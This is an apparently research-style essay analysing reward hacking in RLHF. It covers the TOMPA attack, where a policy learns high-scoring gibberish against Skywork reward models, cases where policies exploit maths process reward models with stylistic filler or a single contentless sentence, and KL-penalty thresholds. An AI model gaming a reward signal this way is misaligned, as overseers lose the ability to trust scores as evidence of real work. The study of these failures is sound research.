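In *Beyond Semantic Manipulation* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning produced complete gibberish. The paper's method, TOMPA, changes how the policy connects to the reward model. In ordinary RLHF, software turns the policy's tokens into text and then splits that text into the reward model's own tokens. TOMPA skips the text and passes the numbers that represent the policy's tokens straight to a reward model with a different vocabulary, where the same numbers stand for other words. A normal answer from the policy therefore reaches the reward model as word salad. Another version scrambles the tokens with a fixed random shuffle of the vocabulary.

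The policy trained with GRPO for ten passes over 10,000 prompts from real ChatGPT users. It generated eight answers per prompt in each pass, for a total of about 800,000 scored answers of up to 2,048 tokens each. Training used no KL penalty. The targets were two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. One was built on Llama 3.1 8B and ranked first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and the other was built on Qwen3 8B and ranked sixth.

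| Text | Average score, Llama-based | Average score, Qwen-based |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled answers before training | −18.15 | about −15 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Attack with token numbers passed directly | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Attack with a shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | +14.81 |

On both reward models, about 98% of the answers from the direct attack outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, even though the winning text is meaningless. For the Qwen-based model, it mixes repeated fragments of Chinese and Arabic with pieces of code such as "assertNotNull". For the Llama-based model, it consists mostly of reserved tokens, which are placeholders set aside in the vocabulary for special purposes.

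The scrambling itself may explain those placeholders. The Qwen policy's vocabulary is larger than Llama's, so the team replaced every token number past the end of the Llama vocabulary with the last valid number. Llama 3.1's vocabulary ends in a block of reserved tokens, so the replacement turns more than 20,000 different Qwen tokens into a single reserved one. A policy that would almost never write a placeholder could therefore produce this one easily.

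### A climb guided by scores alone

High-scoring gibberish is extremely rare among random strings. When Zhang and colleagues scored eight random strings for each prompt on the Llama-based model, the best averaged −2.33 and the worst −4.16. If the scores follow a bell curve, that spread implies a standard deviation of about 0.64, which puts the trained attack more than 50 standard deviations above the mean, too far for blind sampling to find in practice.

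Training found the gibberish in about 1,500 steps, using only the reward model's score for each answer and none of its gradients. The average score on the Llama-based model rose slowly for the first 500 steps and then quickly. A search with gradients is more efficient, but scores alone were enough to climb from −18 to +33, so the lack of gradients can't explain why ordinary RLHF avoids gibberish.

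The starting point made the climb possible. The reward model scored every answer as junk from the first step, but some answers scored slightly higher than others. GRPO needs only such differences, because it normalizes the scores within each group. Eight answers that score between −19 and −17 produce updates as large as eight that score between +16 and +18. Each update reinforced whichever scrambled patterns scored less badly, and the policy then sampled more text like them.

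The argument that exploration keeps policies away from gibberish therefore holds only when the policy starts out fluent, as it usually does in RLHF. It does not show that reinforcement learning is generally unable to find gibberish.

### The low ground between prose and gibberish

The scores in the table suggest a further obstacle. Good prose scores +17 on the Llama-based model and the best gibberish scores +34 or more, but random tokens score −3 and scrambled prose −18. If most text between good prose and the best gibberish scores as badly as these, a fluent policy would have to lose reward before it could reach the gibberish, and policy gradient updates push toward higher reward.

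Suppose seven answers in a group of eight are ordinary and score the same, and the eighth contains a stretch of junk and scores lower. GRPO gives the eighth a normalized advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38 each. Each time junk appears, the policy learns to avoid it.

Partial versions of the winning strings don't score well either. When Zhang and colleagues cut the ends off their attacks, scores were low or negative below 1,024 tokens. The Llama-based model gave about +7 at 1,792 tokens, ten points less than GPT-5's average, and above +30 at 2,048 tokens. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a failure that depends on length. But truncation also changes how a string ends, and reward models of this type normally compute the score at the end of the text, so the ending may matter more than the length. Removing 256 tokens from the beginning instead would distinguish the two explanations.

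Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, saw a similar landscape in a smaller evaluator. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution, and optimized strings of up to 100 tokens to append to wrong solutions. Scores around random strings were scattered and low. Around optimized strings there was a wide region of higher scores, about 2.2 times as large by their measure at 100 tokens, where small changes lowered the score little. An optimizer would have trouble finding such a region but could easily stay in it. The result also fits poorly with gradient regularization, which assumes that exploits are sharp peaks, although that method measures sharpness in the policy's parameters and Tiwari's team varied the tokens.

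In some reward models, however, the score can rise along a path from readable text to gibberish. Tamber and colleagues started their searches from ordinary rejected answers and usually reached a winning score in 50 to 100 edits. When Christian and colleagues started a token search from a correct English answer, the score rose as the text became less grammatical.

A search program can find these routes because it tries so many alternatives. At 256 candidates per step, a search of 49 to 98 steps scores about 12,000 to 25,000 edited versions of one answer and keeps only the best. A policy sees only a handful of its own samples per prompt, and few of them contain the right misspelling in the right place. Other ways to raise the reward, such as longer or more confident answers, turn up in nearly every group of samples. So the low reward for most gibberish probably discourages the policy from drifting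 towards it, and the policy's samples vary too little to reveal the exceptions. A direct test would replace 5%, 10% and 20% of the tokens in good answers with pieces of the winning strings and score the results.

### The run without scrambling

TOMPA differs from ordinary RLHF in two ways, by scrambling the tokens and by omitting the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues report no run that omits the penalty without scrambling the tokens. If a policy that started out fluent stayed readable with β = 0 against the same reward model, its starting point would be enough to explain why RLHF usually finds fluent exploits. If it ended up producing reserved tokens, the penalty would be the main reason.

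Adding a penalty to TOMPA would not answer the question. The penalty compares the policy's tokens before scrambling with what the reference model would write, so it would keep the policy close to text that scrambling turns into word salad, which scores −18. In a run without scrambling, some of the strings might also never reach the reward model, because software that converts tokens into text commonly drops reserved tokens.

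The nearest substitute comes from Tiwari and colleagues, who used both kinds of optimization on the same evaluators. For one of them, a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, an optimized string of 100 tokens raised the average score of wrong solutions from 0.24 to 0.95 out of 1, and from 0.31 to 0.92 on problems the search hadn't used. Much of the string consisted of formatting marks and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus".

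The team then trained a fluent model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO against the same evaluator on problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. Scores rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never passed 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. When the team reworded its solutions on new problems without changing the mathematics, the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. By that measure, 43% of the gain came from style. The rest remained after rewording, but accuracy was too low for it to have come from solving the problems.

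Reinforcement learning succeeded against a second evaluator, built on Qwen, where token search failed. Adding the best 100-token string to the solutions lowered their score from 0.66 to 0.44. The trained policy learned to answer every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This evaluator checks for the first wrong step, and that sentence contains none because it makes no claim. It therefore scored 1.0, the maximum.

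Both of these runs had a fluent start and no scrambling, and ended in readable exploits. They don't establish what role the penalty played, because the paper doesn't give β. *Reward Under Attack* also concerns mathematical evaluators whose scores stop at 1, so strange text could gain little extra reward.

Other runs with a fluent start produced some junk. *Manifold Percolation* (2025), a preprint that proposes a different way to keep a policy near its starting point, describes a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on a sentiment reward. The model did well at first and then collapsed into endless repetition, while its reward stayed higher than that of the coherent alternative. Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiment had a matching result with an older model and the same sort of narrow reward.

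*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a language model trained on its own verdicts about its stories. The stories stayed fluent, but stray non-English tokens and symbols appeared in them. In one sentence about how long a reporter had covered small-town oddities, a string of underscores and symbols replaces the number of years, and the rest of the sentence is normal. The paper classes this as reward hacking, but without a substitution test like the one proposed for the goblins, the symbols could also be drift.

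Unstable training can produce nonsense even when the reward doesn't favor it. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model that produced nonsensical and repetitive outputs while being trained to write programs for Nvidia graphics processors. The team attributed this to unstable training and tried a KL penalty with β = 0.001, but the reward stopped improving. Limiting the size of each update more tightly worked instead.

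Removing the KL penalty can also make a policy worse without producing gibberish. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), PPO against an ordinary reward model had a much lower win rate and a high KL divergence without the penalty. When the researchers fine-tuned the reward model so that it tended to underrate answers instead of overrating them, the policy did better without the penalty than with it. The penalty's value therefore depended on how badly the reward model overrated unfamiliar text. A low win rate doesn't show that the policy wrote gibberish, because padding can lower it just as easily.

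### What the penalty would charge

The break-even rule, under which a string's advantage must exceed β*L*, gives an estimate of the KL penalty's share. Nobody has published *L* for these strings, so the estimate below is only an illustration. It assumes 10 nats per token, the figure for the Starling string, and uses GPT-5's average score in place of the best readable text's score.

A 2,048-token string then has an *L* of 20,480 nats, so at β = 0.1 it would need an advantage of 2,048 points to offset the penalty. The direct attack on the Llama-based model has an advantage of 16.2 points and the shuffled one has 26.3, so their advantages exceed the penalty only when β is below 0.0008 and 0.0013 respectively. The penalty would be 205 to 410 points at a β of 0.01 to 0.02, the range that worked best for InstructGPT and that Tamber and colleagues also used.

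Ten nats per token is probably too high for such repetitive text, since each repetition is easier to predict than the last. At 3 nats per token the thresholds rise to about 0.003 and 0.004, and at 1 nat to about 0.008 and 0.013, which reaches the range developers use. But a policy trained on this reward model could probably write readable answers that score above GPT-5's, which would shrink the advantage. If readable text could reach +25, the direct attack's advantage would be only 8.6 points, and its threshold at 10 nats per token would fall to 0.0004.

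Cutting the string short to reduce the penalty doesn't help, since at 1,792 tokens it already scores lower than good prose. A few junk tokens in an otherwise normal story incur a much smaller penalty. Five of them at 10 nats each lower the score by half a point at β = 0.01, which a small error in the evaluator could offset.

A weight of 0.001 is used in practice, for example in the *Kevin* experiment, but it can't be compared directly with the thresholds above because GRPO weighs the penalty against normalized scores. If a group's standard deviation is 2 points, a weight of 0.001 subtracts 0.002 points per nat, and under the 10-nat assumption neither attack would gain enough reward to offset the penalty. With β = 0, as in TOMPA and many recent training recipes, any string that outscores good prose improves the objective, and only the path of training keeps a policy from reaching it.
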